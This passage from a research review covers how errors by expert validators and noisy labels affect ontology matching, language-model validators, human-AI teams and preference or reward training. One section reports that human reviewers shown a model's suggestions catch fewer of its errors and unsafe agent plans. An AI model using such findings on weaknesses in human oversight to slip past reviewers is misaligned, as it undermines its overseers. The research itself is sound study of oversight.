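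JarvisOM still gains from this validator only because its automatic mode scores so poorly, at 0.169. On the ontologies about academic conferences, the same seven or eight answers cover about half of the output rather than half a percent, and Li and colleagues found that the damage there grew only in proportion to the errors.

To detect whether a validator's mistakes cause further errors, Li and colleagues score each output a second time, against a copy of the reference that contains those mistakes. The copy omits mappings the validator wrongly rejected and includes those she wrongly accepted. A program that applies her answers only to the mappings she was asked about should score as well against this copy as it does with a perfect validator. If her mistakes spread to other mappings, the score should fall.

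| System (Anatomy data) | Perfect validator | 30% errors, against the reference | 30% errors, against the validator's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML (2018) | 0.956 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| ALIN (2018) | 0.902 | 0.770 | 0.912 |
| XMap (2018) | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.895 |
| LogMap (2018) | 0.909 | 0.872 | 0.812 |
| ServOMBI (2015) | 0.763 | 0.597 | 0.683 |
| JarvisOM (2015) | 0.755 | 0.493 | 0.493 |

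The test works as intended for AML. At a 30% error rate, the validator wrongly accepted about 71 mappings and wrongly rejected about 17, and AML's output gained about 70 wrong mappings and lost about 14 correct ones. The damage is linear, and the score against the validator's own answers stays flat. At the same error rate, JarvisOM scores the same against the original reference as against the validator's answers, because changing a couple of entries in a reference of about 1,500 mappings doesn't affect the score. Nearly all the damage to JarvisOM's output came from what its classifiers inferred.

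A score can also fall without amplification. ServOMBI never proposes about 560 of the mappings in the reference. When the validator wrongly rejects three in ten of the correct mappings it does propose, its output shrinks but those 560 stay in the copy, so its recall against the copy falls. This alone would lower the F-measure to about 0.68, the value Li and colleagues measured.

LogMap's validator wrongly accepted 263 mappings and wrongly rejected 86, but the output gained only about 67 wrong mappings and lost about 42 correct ones. If each answer had decided its own mapping, the F-measure against the true reference would have been about 0.80 instead of 0.872. LogMap's score against the validator's answers fell largely because its output did not reproduce many of her mistakes. One possible reason is that wrongly accepted mappings often compete with a correct one and are discarded. LogMap's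 inferences reduced the harm on these data, even though its design allows mistakes to spread.

Wrong answers also change the validator's workload. In 2015, LogMap's questions rose from 590 with a perfect validator to 663 at a 30% error rate, because a mistaken answer during repair can make the program ask about alternatives. ALIN's requests fell from 602 to 552. It follows up each accepted mapping with questions about related concepts, so when the validator wrongly rejects a mapping, ALIN doesn't ask follow-up questions that might have found more mappings.

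### Language models as validators

Improving a system's automatic mode lowers $d$, as happened with ALIN over several years. A language model can lower $d$ for another program immediately by answering the questions meant for the expert.

Lushnei and colleagues tested this by sending LogMap's unclear cases to inexpensive models. Each prompt contains the names of the two concepts, a broader category for each and, in the best-performing version, their synonyms, followed by a true-or-false question about whether the two concepts mean the same thing. A thousand questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost two or three cents.

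Over the nine tasks, LogMap with Gemini 2.5 Flash performed about as well as LogMap with a simulated validator that errs 20% of the time. It did better than that on OMIM–ORDO and worse on FMA–SNOMED. This fits the error rates in the first table of this section, which average 23% for Gemini. A test found no significant difference from the 20% validator, but a test on only nine tasks could have missed a real one. The average F-measure rose from 0.737 to 0.749.

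Gemini 2.0 Flash improved the F-measure on all nine tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better judge on average, lowered it on two of them, although Lushnei and colleagues write that the models improved it on all tasks.

Lushnei and colleagues also report that a simulated validator with a 30% error rate beat the automatic mode, whereas the OAEI's 2025 results for LogMap on the Anatomy data show a small loss at that rate. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference, because an imperfect validator has more chances to do harm when a program often asks about cases it would have got right anyway. Lushnei and colleagues referred 259 mappings on the Anatomy task, and LogMap's own decisions were wrong on 36% of them. LogMap's 2018 entry in the Interactive track referred 1,164 mappings to its validator, and perfect answers removed only about 91 wrong ones from the output.

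Human experts should now be compared with language models rather than with LogMap's automatic mode. On the mouse and human data, an expert who erred at random 20% of the time would make far fewer mistakes than LogMap's default (36%) but more than Gemini (12%). On OMIM–ORDO, the error rate an expert must beat falls from 54% to 10%. Lushnei and colleagues tested no human experts, so nobody knows how many would beat it. Stronger models would presumably lower it further.

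The reference mappings are public, so they may have been in the models' training data and given the models an unfair advantage. Lushnei and colleagues checked by asking a model about pairs of identifiers without names, and its answers were no better than chance. This rules out memorisation of the identifier pairs, but the model could still have learned from a medical vocabulary that the two *names* are synonyms. That knowledge would be useful to someone who only wants the mappings, but it could make the models look better here than they would be on newly written ontologies.

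### When people review a strong model's decisions

Outside ontology matching, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

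The average combines two opposite effects, as one would expect from the break-even rule. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as a validator does.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this difference with two tasks from a single study that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people working with the AI 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people working with the AI 90%.

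In the bird task, people working with the AI reached 90% accuracy, but they would have reached only 81% if they had replaced all of its answers with their own. They did better because they kept some of the AI's answers and overrode others, and mostly chose well, which the rule doesn't account for. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, and the results varied enormously between experiments for reasons that their analysis only partly explains.

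Most of those experiments predate today's language models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large test, which used 3,957 questions resembling AI oversight work, such as judging whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Groups of three people recruited online voted on each question and were right on 62.5%, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet.

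The difference in accuracy between the people and the model has two parts. The *opportunity* is the share of questions that the people get right and the model gets wrong, and the *risk* is the reverse. The gain from using a validator's answers is the opportunity minus the risk, which is another form of the break-even rule. Here the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk 15.5%, so replacing all of the model's answers with the human ones would lower accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. But someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78% of the questions, so the people had a lot to contribute even though they were less accurate overall.

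The hard part is finding the right questions to refer. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model, using several rules for choosing between the people's answer and the model's. Even when they picked the best-scoring rule for each combination after seeing the scores, the result was on average 0.3 points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

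Referring the cases on which the model is least confident may not be enough for human validators to improve the results, because questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the majority of their human raters on 49.9%. On 122 test questions drawn from the model's least confident answers, the model's accuracy dropped to 37.7%, but that of the unaided people dropped to 28.4%. These validators therefore did worse than the model even with a $d$ of 62%. Over the whole test set, the best rule for combining the model's and people's answers added 0.4 points, a gain too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero.

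The raters in both studies were members of the public. Xu and colleagues point out that domain experts might do much better, especially on questions that need specialist knowledge. Where the model is nearly always right, even experts have little room to improve on it. GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of one set of factual questions correctly, so if a person's verdict replaced every answer, accuracy would improve only if that person erred on fewer than 1.7% of the questions.

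In at least one study, human reviewers improved accuracy even though the model was better than the typical reviewer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied fact-checking of AI-written sentences. They used the AI's confidence to decide which sentences to refer to people, and the combination was more accurate than the AI or the people alone. Reviewers relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without the AI's verdict.

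Showing reviewers a model's answers can make them worse at catching its errors, because their mistakes become more like the model's. In one arrangement that Shi and colleagues tested, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy was 61.7%, close to the 62.5% for unaided reviewers. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on those Sonnet got right it rose by 7.3 points. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, but a second kind of assistance, with Gemini, showed the same pattern. Unaided groups recognised 89.7% of the detailed plans that were unsafe, while those who saw Sonnet's suggestions recognised 81.2%.

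## What random errors do to a model trained on expert labels

When an expert's answers serve as training labels, the correct ones can outweigh the mistakes. A model can therefore learn something useful from experts whose error rate would make them worthless or even harmful as validators for most of the matching programs in the earlier sections.

### Why random flips weaken a signal without reversing it

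Suppose an expert labels 100 correct mappings that pair "hepatic" with "liver" and wrongly rejects 30 of them. If each answer decides only its own mapping, the output loses those 30. A classifier that treats the word pair as a single pattern is trained on 70 acceptances and 30 rejections of it, so it accepts all 100 mappings. If errors are random and occur at a rate of 30%, the chance that at least half of the 100 answers are wrong is about 1 in 45,000.

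To see what happens in general, write the right label as $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and let each label flip with probability $e$. The average observed label is then

$$(1-e)\,y + e\,(-y) = (1-2e)\,y$$

Random errors at rate $e$ multiply the average signal in the labels by $1-2e$. The signal weakens but keeps its sign when $e$ is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above one half the average signal has the wrong sign.

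A weaker signal takes more data to detect. The average of $n$ labels has a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a signal that has shrunk to $1-2e$ of its original size takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to detect equally well.

| Error rate | Signal left | Labels needed, compared with no errors | What 10,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times | 3,600 |
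| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times | 400 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times | 100 |

On these figures, one label from an expert who errs 10% of the time is worth four from people who err 30% of the time, so the expert is better value if she charges less than four times as much per label.

The formula is most accurate for close calls, where even error-free labels would split almost evenly. If 55% of error-free judgements favour one of two replies, it takes about 890 error-free labels to put the average three standard errors from an even split, and about 5,600 labels if 30% are flipped at random. If 90% favour it, the numbers are 5 and 79. Random flips increase the number of labels needed by a larger factor for clear preferences (16 instead of 6.3), but clear preferences need few labels either way.

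Angluin and Laird (1988) proved the classical version of this result in *Learning from Noisy Examples*. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels will very probably find a nearly correct rule, given enough examples and any error rate below one half. Their proof requires a number of examples that grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is an upper limit on the error rate and must be known in advance. They also assume that the correct rule belongs to a finite set of candidates, that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that every label flips independently with the same probability.

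Expert labels rarely meet that last condition (see the next section). Even when the errors are random, the learner needs enough labels for each pattern, and it has to generalise instead of memorising. JarvisOM, the matching program, had too few labels because it trained its classifiers on seven or eight answers. Even if seven answers all concerned the same pattern, a majority of them would be wrong 13% of the time at a 30% error rate. A large neural network can memorise every label in its training data, including the wrong ones, but it usually learns the general patterns first. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the model before it memorises the wrong labels to find suspect ones in robot training. It drops a label if the half-trained model's prediction differs strongly from it, and reverses the label if the difference is extreme.

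### What flips do to a preference

Developers usually turn preference labels into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each reply has a score $r$, and the probability that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between the scores, called the margin:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(r_A - r_B)\right)}$$

If 90% of error-free judgements favour A, the margin is $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the formula for the preference that remains visible after flips:

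$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

With 30% of labels flipped, the 90% preference for reply A appears in the data as $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 66\%$. Reply A is still preferred, but the margin a reward model learns is now $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, which is coincidentally also about 0.66.

The smaller margin makes the language model favour A less strongly. During training, developers reward high-scoring replies and penalise the model for moving away from its starting version. If that version produced A and B equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the best model under clean labels produces A nine times as often as B. Under the flipped labels, it produces A only about twice as often.

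Flips also compress the differences between strong preferences. With 30% of labels flipped, a 99% preference has a learned margin of 0.83 instead of its true margin of 4.60, and no learned margin can exceed 0.85. The reward model still ranks the replies correctly but barely distinguishes a clear preference from an overwhelming one.

Someone who knows the error rate can undo the shrinkage, because $(0.66-0.3)/(1-0.6)$ gives back the original 0.9. But dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the sampling error by 2.5. The correction doesn't recover the lost information, so training still requires extra labels.

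### How many wrong preference labels training survives

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early controlled test of how label errors affect a model. It estimates that 20 to 40% of the preference labels used to train language models disagree with the ground truth, such as domain experts' judgement. On one benchmark, the figure for crowd workers was 19 to 37%.

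Gao and colleagues simulated the validator with an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled pairs of outputs from a smaller model (T5-Large, 770 million parameters), with error rates from 5 to 50%, on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying in a dialogue. They then trained the smaller model on those labels with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred reply more probable relative to the starting version. They measured the result as a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's output above the starting model's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the starting model.

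Training still helped at a 45% error rate but did harm at 50%. Below 30%, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points, while above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The factor $1-2e$, where $e$ is the error rate, explains the difference. Going from 10% to 20% errors removes a quarter of the remaining signal, and going from 40% to 50% removes all of it. Others have since cited the 30-point figure without saying which error rates it applies to. Xu and colleagues, for instance, give it as a possible effect of 10% more flipped labels without adding that it applies only to data that are already nearly worthless.

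A break-even rate above 45% is far higher than any in ontology matching, but the experiment's conditions were favourable. As in the OAEI's simulations, the same source was used to provide the right answers and to judge the results. Gao and colleagues also tested only models that are small by today's standards.

At the same error rate, there was no significant difference in harm between random label flips and errors that fell mostly on pairs with similar scores. Discarding those pairs consistently improved the results when the errors clustered there, even though a strict threshold removed more than half of the data. It did not help against random flips, which affected clear pairs as often as close ones. The filter also relied on the reward model that defined the correct labels, which a real developer would not have. Stronger penalties for moving away from the starting model generally did not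 help and sometimes worsened the results.

A theoretical account came from Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* They treat each training example as a point in the model's internal space, with the two kinds of examples clustered around two directions. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly stays close to zero until the error rate comes near one half, and the gap to one half narrows as the number of examples grows. For less distinct clusters, the number of examples needed to tolerate an error rate $e$ grows at least as fast as

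$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2e)^2}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. The familiar cost of random errors therefore multiplies with the difficulty of the task. Halving $\gamma$ makes it four times as expensive to tolerate the same error rate.

The proof covers a limited number of training steps on a fixed set of labels, which is how developers often fine-tune language models. Im and Li checked the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B by randomly flipping 0 to 50% of the labels, in steps of five points, with ten runs for each setting. One set of statements was about a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other was about a willingness to make "acausal trades". The model's internal representations separate the two sides of the trades set much more widely (a distance of 18.3 against 5.1). As predicted, accuracy on the trades set held up to a higher error rate, while accuracy on the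 safety set soon fell almost in a straight line. A smaller Llama model separated both sets less well and tolerated fewer errors, while an instruction-tuned version separated them better and tolerated more.

The tolerable error rate therefore depends on the learner as well as the labeller, as it did for matching programs. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training to see whether a data set needs a method built for noisy labels. The statements they used are much simpler than pairs of long replies, so the curves are better evidence for the shape of the decline than for any particular threshold.

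The experimenters avoided HH-RLHF, a popular set of preference labels, because other researchers estimate that 25 to 30% of its labels are already wrong. Random flips added to such data compound the existing errors. The fraction of signal that remains is 1 minus twice the error rate, so if 25% of the original labels were wrong, the supposedly clean baseline would already have lost half of its signal. Adding 20% random flips would reduce the remaining signal to $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, which corresponds to a true error rate of 35%.

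### What a correction can recover

A correction that treats all labels alike can only rescale the signal. Doing better requires identifying which labels are likely to be wrong.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use a training procedure that can treat part of any surprising label as a mistake, at a small penalty each time. They prove that the resulting reward model can be as accurate as one trained on clean labels if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the data set. The guarantee doesn't cover a fixed error rate, such as 10%, because the wrong labels then grow as fast as the data. The method still usually helped in tests on simulated robots. On a hopping robot, with errors concentrated on close pairs at the highest error level tested, it raised the return from 36% to 65% of what training on the true reward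 achieves. In one of the 27 comparisons, a running robot with a few badly wrong labels, it lowered the return from 94% to 90%.

Xu and colleagues designed FA-DPO for errors that depend on content, reasoning that a labeller is more likely to slip on some pairs than on others, such as those with long replies. FA-DPO estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its length, how predictable the text is to the model, and the current margin. It then replaces the fixed $e$ in the flipping formula above with that estimate.

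In ordinary DPO, each label pulls on the model with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that label, so the least probable labels pull hardest. A label with a probability of 10% has a pull of 0.90. If the estimated probability that the label was flipped is 30%, FA-DPO reduces that pull to about 0.11. At an estimated 50% the pull is zero, and above 50% FA-DPO trains the model towards the opposite label.

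To test this, Xu and colleagues built a program that flipped 10% to 40% of the labels based on features of each pair. These are systematic errors, as defined in the first section. The table gives their results for Pythia-1B, a small language model. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the model ranks correctly, and win rate is how often another language model judged it better than the starting version.

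| Data and score | Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH_Golden, accuracy | DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| | FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| HH_Golden, win rate | DPO | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| | FA-DPO | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 78.6 |
| UltraFeedback, accuracy | DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| | FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
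| UltraFeedback, win rate | DPO | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| | FA-DPO | 66.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |

On HH_Golden, flipping 40% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's accuracy by 40 points, and FA-DPO recovered practically all of that loss. The UltraFeedback rows are a looser comparison because the runs without added flips used a larger, unfiltered training set. FA-DPO's advantage persisted in larger models. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels flipped, using FA-DPO instead of DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65.0% to 78.9% and its win rate from 56.1% to 68.5%.

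In the second pair of rows, with only 10% flips, DPO still ranked 93.5% of the pairs correctly, but its win rate dropped to 34%, so the model wrote worse replies than before training. The break-even error rate here is below 10%, compared with more than 45% in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The models, data and judges differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the kind of error. But the result does show that a model can keep ranking replies well while writing worse ones, so ranking accuracy alone can't establish that training worked despite the errors.

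FA-DPO's near-complete recovery also probably overstates how well it would handle real labellers' mistakes. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic model of the pair's features, and FA-DPO estimates them with another logistic model. They made the test harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features, but its model still had roughly the right form. Real labellers' mistakes may not follow any such formula. If the flips were purely random, the features would not help predict them, and FA-DPO could learn only the overall error rate.

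Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, look for unreliable people instead of error-prone pairs. If an annotator is right with probability $\eta$ and the model assigns probability $p$ to her label, the label is correct with probability

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If an annotator is right 70% of the time, a label to which the model assigns 90% probability is almost certainly correct ($w = 0.95$), and one to which it assigns 10% is probably wrong ($w = 0.21$). RE-PO trains the model on each label with weight $w$ and on the opposite label with weight $1-w$. It then sets the annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of her labels and repeats the process. Statisticians have used this kind of alternation to combine reports from unreliable observers since the 1970s.

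Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four training methods, including DPO, on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It generally improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a common test of chatbot replies, by up to 7.0 percentage points. This gain is measured against the same methods without RE-PO rather than against training on clean labels, so it doesn't show how much of the damage from label errors was repaired. They also prove that the procedure finds each annotator's true reliability, but only if the model's own probabilities are already correct. In practice, the procedure uses the model to estimate the annotators' reliability while training the model on their labels. If most annotators share a mistake, the model learns it, and RE-PO rates the few who were right as less reliable.

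### Can a model outperform its teachers?

If errors are random, a student can easily surpass its teacher. The classifier in the "hepatic" example was right about all 100 mappings after learning from an expert who was right about 70. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues asked whether this also happens when the teacher is simply less capable. This matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are. They had a weak language model label the training data for a stronger one. A GPT-4-level model with a GPT-2-level teacher closed a substantial part of the gap between them, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026).

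Correct labels outnumbering random errors can't fully explain why a strong model avoids a weak model's mistakes, because those mistakes follow patterns that the strong model could learn to copy. Theorists have therefore looked for other reasons. The strong model may have a richer internal representation than the weak one, it may face stronger penalties against fitting every label, or its training may stop before it learns the mistakes.

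One line of theory ties the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the relation as

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder that is zero only in an ideal case. A student that reproduces every label has a misfit of zero, so the formula guarantees no improvement. But disagreement alone doesn't prove that a student is good. If it disagrees for bad reasons, $\epsilon$ is large and the bound is weak.

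Later papers describe limits on how far a model can surpass its teachers. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models trained by weak teachers still perform worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can ruin training when the new cases differ from the old ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses weak labels that are biased, meaning wrong in the same direction on average. Within its framework, brief training on these labels does not converge on the truth, however many labels there are. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) notes that many theories of how models surpass their teachers are abstract and don't guarantee that ordinary training will find the better solution. The evidence supports the claim that a model can surpass fallible teachers, but it doesn't support relying on this to remove any particular mistake.

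### Flipped rewards in reasoning training

Some of the largest claims about how much error a model can tolerate in training come from a method that uses no human validator. To improve a model's reasoning, developers have it produce several answers to a maths or programming problem, and a program rewards the answers that match an answer key or pass a set of tests. Errors in the feedback therefore come from the automatic check or its answer key, not from an expert judging each output.

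The arithmetic is the same. If the check wrongly accepts a share $a$ of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share $b$ of the right ones, a right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

which equals $1-2e$ when both rates are $e$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes noisy checks by the same two rates and interprets $J$ as their distance from random guessing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that learning slows down when $J$ is positive, stops at zero and goes backwards below it, at least in code generation. The two errors aren't quite interchangeable. At $J = 0.3$, a check that mostly erred by rejecting left the model with a score of 16.0, and one that mostly erred by accepting left it with 14.6, against 20.8 with a correct check.

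In one study the survey covers, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of 500 maths problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study in the survey, flipping the rewards of just 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

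Results for Qwen models should be interpreted with particular care. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems, so they were probably in its training data. Researchers still disagree about how random rewards improve the score. But because the model gains 21 points without any information from the check, its results can't be used to measure how much wrong information it tolerates. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen.

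Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the high tolerance for errors. An earlier study trained a model on a set of answers that were supposedly all wrong and came within 5% of the result from training on correct answers. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those "wrong" answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the check failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang then filtered the whole set with language models and manual checks, and removed 16.4% of it.

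Trained with the remaining 12,769 wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on the same 500 problems than the version trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. That model is the right baseline because it separates the effect of the answers from the improvement any reward would have produced. The loss was smaller at lower error rates, starting at 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers. Five improved training algorithms, some of them designed for noisy rewards, did no better than the standard one when half of the answers were wrong.

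These wrong answers came from the model itself rather than from random flips, so training rewarded mistakes that it was already inclined to make. Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two camps by arguing that models withstand random flips fairly well but not wrong labels that match their own errors. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong one and found much more tolerance. Up to 30% wrong answers made little difference in most settings, and Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science even when 70% were wrong. Llama on the same subjects and Qwen on graph problems began to deteriorate at 50%. Some of the replacement answers may have been correct, as some were in the data that Zhu and Kang cleaned.

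The limit of one half applies only to labels with two options, so Qwen's 70% doesn't contradict it. A flipped preference label always rewards the worse reply, but a wrong entry in an answer key rewards only one particular wrong number, so the correct entries can still outweigh the wrong ones when they are in the minority.

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set in which annotators had translated questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). One researcher corrected each query and another verified the correction. Across five models, training on the original queries gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. This experiment comes closer to an expert's errors than the others with answer keys, and Zhu and Kang stress that such errors are systematic and depend on the question.

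## When errors are shared or predictable

Most of the error rates so far come from simulations that spread mistakes evenly over the questions. Real experts' mistakes tend to follow patterns, so two experts with the same error rate can have opposite effects on a system that learns from them.

Suppose a classifier learns from an expert which words are synonyms. It sees ten equally common word pairs, such as "hepatic" and "liver", all of them true synonyms, and follows the majority of the labels for each pair. One expert rejects a random 30% of the mappings she sees. Another doesn't know a word in three of the pairs, so she always rejects mappings that contain those pairs and judges the rest correctly. Both experts have an error rate of 30%.

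| Labels per word pair | Pairs learned wrongly, random errors | Pairs learned wrongly, systematic errors | Confidence in each wrong rule, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 67% |
| 5 | 16% | 30% | 86% |
| 25 | 2% | 30% | 96% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 30% | 99% |

(The last column assumes that the classifier starts with one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection, a common way to keep it from being certain after a single label.)

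Collecting more labels offsets the random errors, but it also makes the classifier more confident in the three wrong rules it learned from the systematic ones. A second expert with the same gap in her vocabulary would add labels with the same errors. However, systematic errors are easy to fix once somebody notices them. Telling the expert what "hepatic" means corrects all her mistakes on that word, whereas someone has to find random mistakes one at a time.

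How well a learner of this kind does depends on whether the expert is wrong more than half the time on particular kinds of item, which her overall error rate doesn't show. Suppose she is wrong 60% of the time on half of the word pairs and never on the rest. Her overall error rate is 30%, but with enough labels the classifier will be wrong on 50% of the pairs. Depending on how the expert's errors are distributed, the same 30% rate could leave a classifier wrong on anything from none of the items to almost 60% of them.

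The difference matters less when each answer decides only its own mapping, because both experts then cause the same number of wrong decisions, although the second expert's wrong decisions all involve the same few words.

### Where experts' mistakes cluster

Li and colleagues trace validators' mistakes to gaps in their knowledge of the subject, of ontologies or of the matching software. They think lack of subject knowledge is probably the main source, especially in fields with specialised terms. A doctor who knows the subject but not how ontologies work may accept a mapping that makes medical sense but contradicts the structure of the two vocabularies. Someone new to the matching software may misread what it displays. In each case, knowing about the gap helps predict which items the validator will get wrong.

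Ontologies themselves contain experts' mistakes, and these cluster too. In *Is the crowd better as an assistant or a replacement*, Mortensen, Telis and colleagues (2016) had five experts check 200 relationships in the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary that biologists use to describe what genes do. These relationships followed logically from other definitions in the ontology and were not stated directly. The experts found 16 errors. Nine wrongly classified something as a response to acid (the response to ozone, for example), five wrongly classified something as a response to metal nanoparticles, and two confused regions or membranes within the cell. Mortensen and colleagues attribute the acid and metal errors to ambiguous naming, so two misunderstandings account for 14 of the 16 errors.

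The five experts all agreed on 124 of the 200 relationships in the first round, and on 156 after reading one another's anonymous comments. On 19 relationships, fewer than four experts agreed, and the researchers left those out of the reference.

Mortensen and colleagues also asked 25 online workers about each relationship, in eight variants with different platforms, pay and screening. They scored the pooled answers by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen correct relationship as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight variants scored between 0.44 and 0.73, and three did worse than guessing.

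Those scores are hard to explain if the workers made independent mistakes. The pooling method estimated a typical worker's sensitivity at about 66% and specificity at about 72%. If 25 such workers erred independently, a simple count of their votes would give an AUC above 0.99. Many of them probably made the same mistakes. The pooling method has no answer key and estimates each worker's ability largely from agreement with the others, so it rates workers who share a misconception as competent. With only 16 wrong relationships, the AUC is imprecise, but the gap is too large for imprecision alone to explain.

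Screening for better workers didn't solve the problem. In three of the four comparisons, screened workers scored lower than unscreened ones on the same platform at the same pay. A good record on other tasks doesn't mean that a worker understands specialized terms such as "stromal side of plastid inner membrane".

The same method had worked well on SNOMED CT, the clinical vocabulary, in an earlier study by Mortensen, Minty and colleagues (2014), *Using the wisdom of the crowds to find critical errors*. The crowd's AUC was 0.83, about as good as a single expert's, at a quarter of the cost. The 200 relationships included 39 errors. Laypeople can often recognise the kind of mistake the ontology contained, such as listing diabetes as a disorder of the abdomen.

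Experts in the SNOMED CT study agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). If each expert marked about a fifth of the relationships as wrong, two experts would have disagreed on about 13% of them. This figure leaves out every mistake that both experts made, so it is not an error rate.

Better information can reduce mistakes caused by ignorance. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Noy and others in which people without domain knowledge performed almost as well as domain experts when they had enough context, but add that this probably depends on the field. The Gene Ontology results support this caution. Workers saw a definition of every concept, but the experts rated neither definition as useful for 114 of the 181 relationships on which they agreed.

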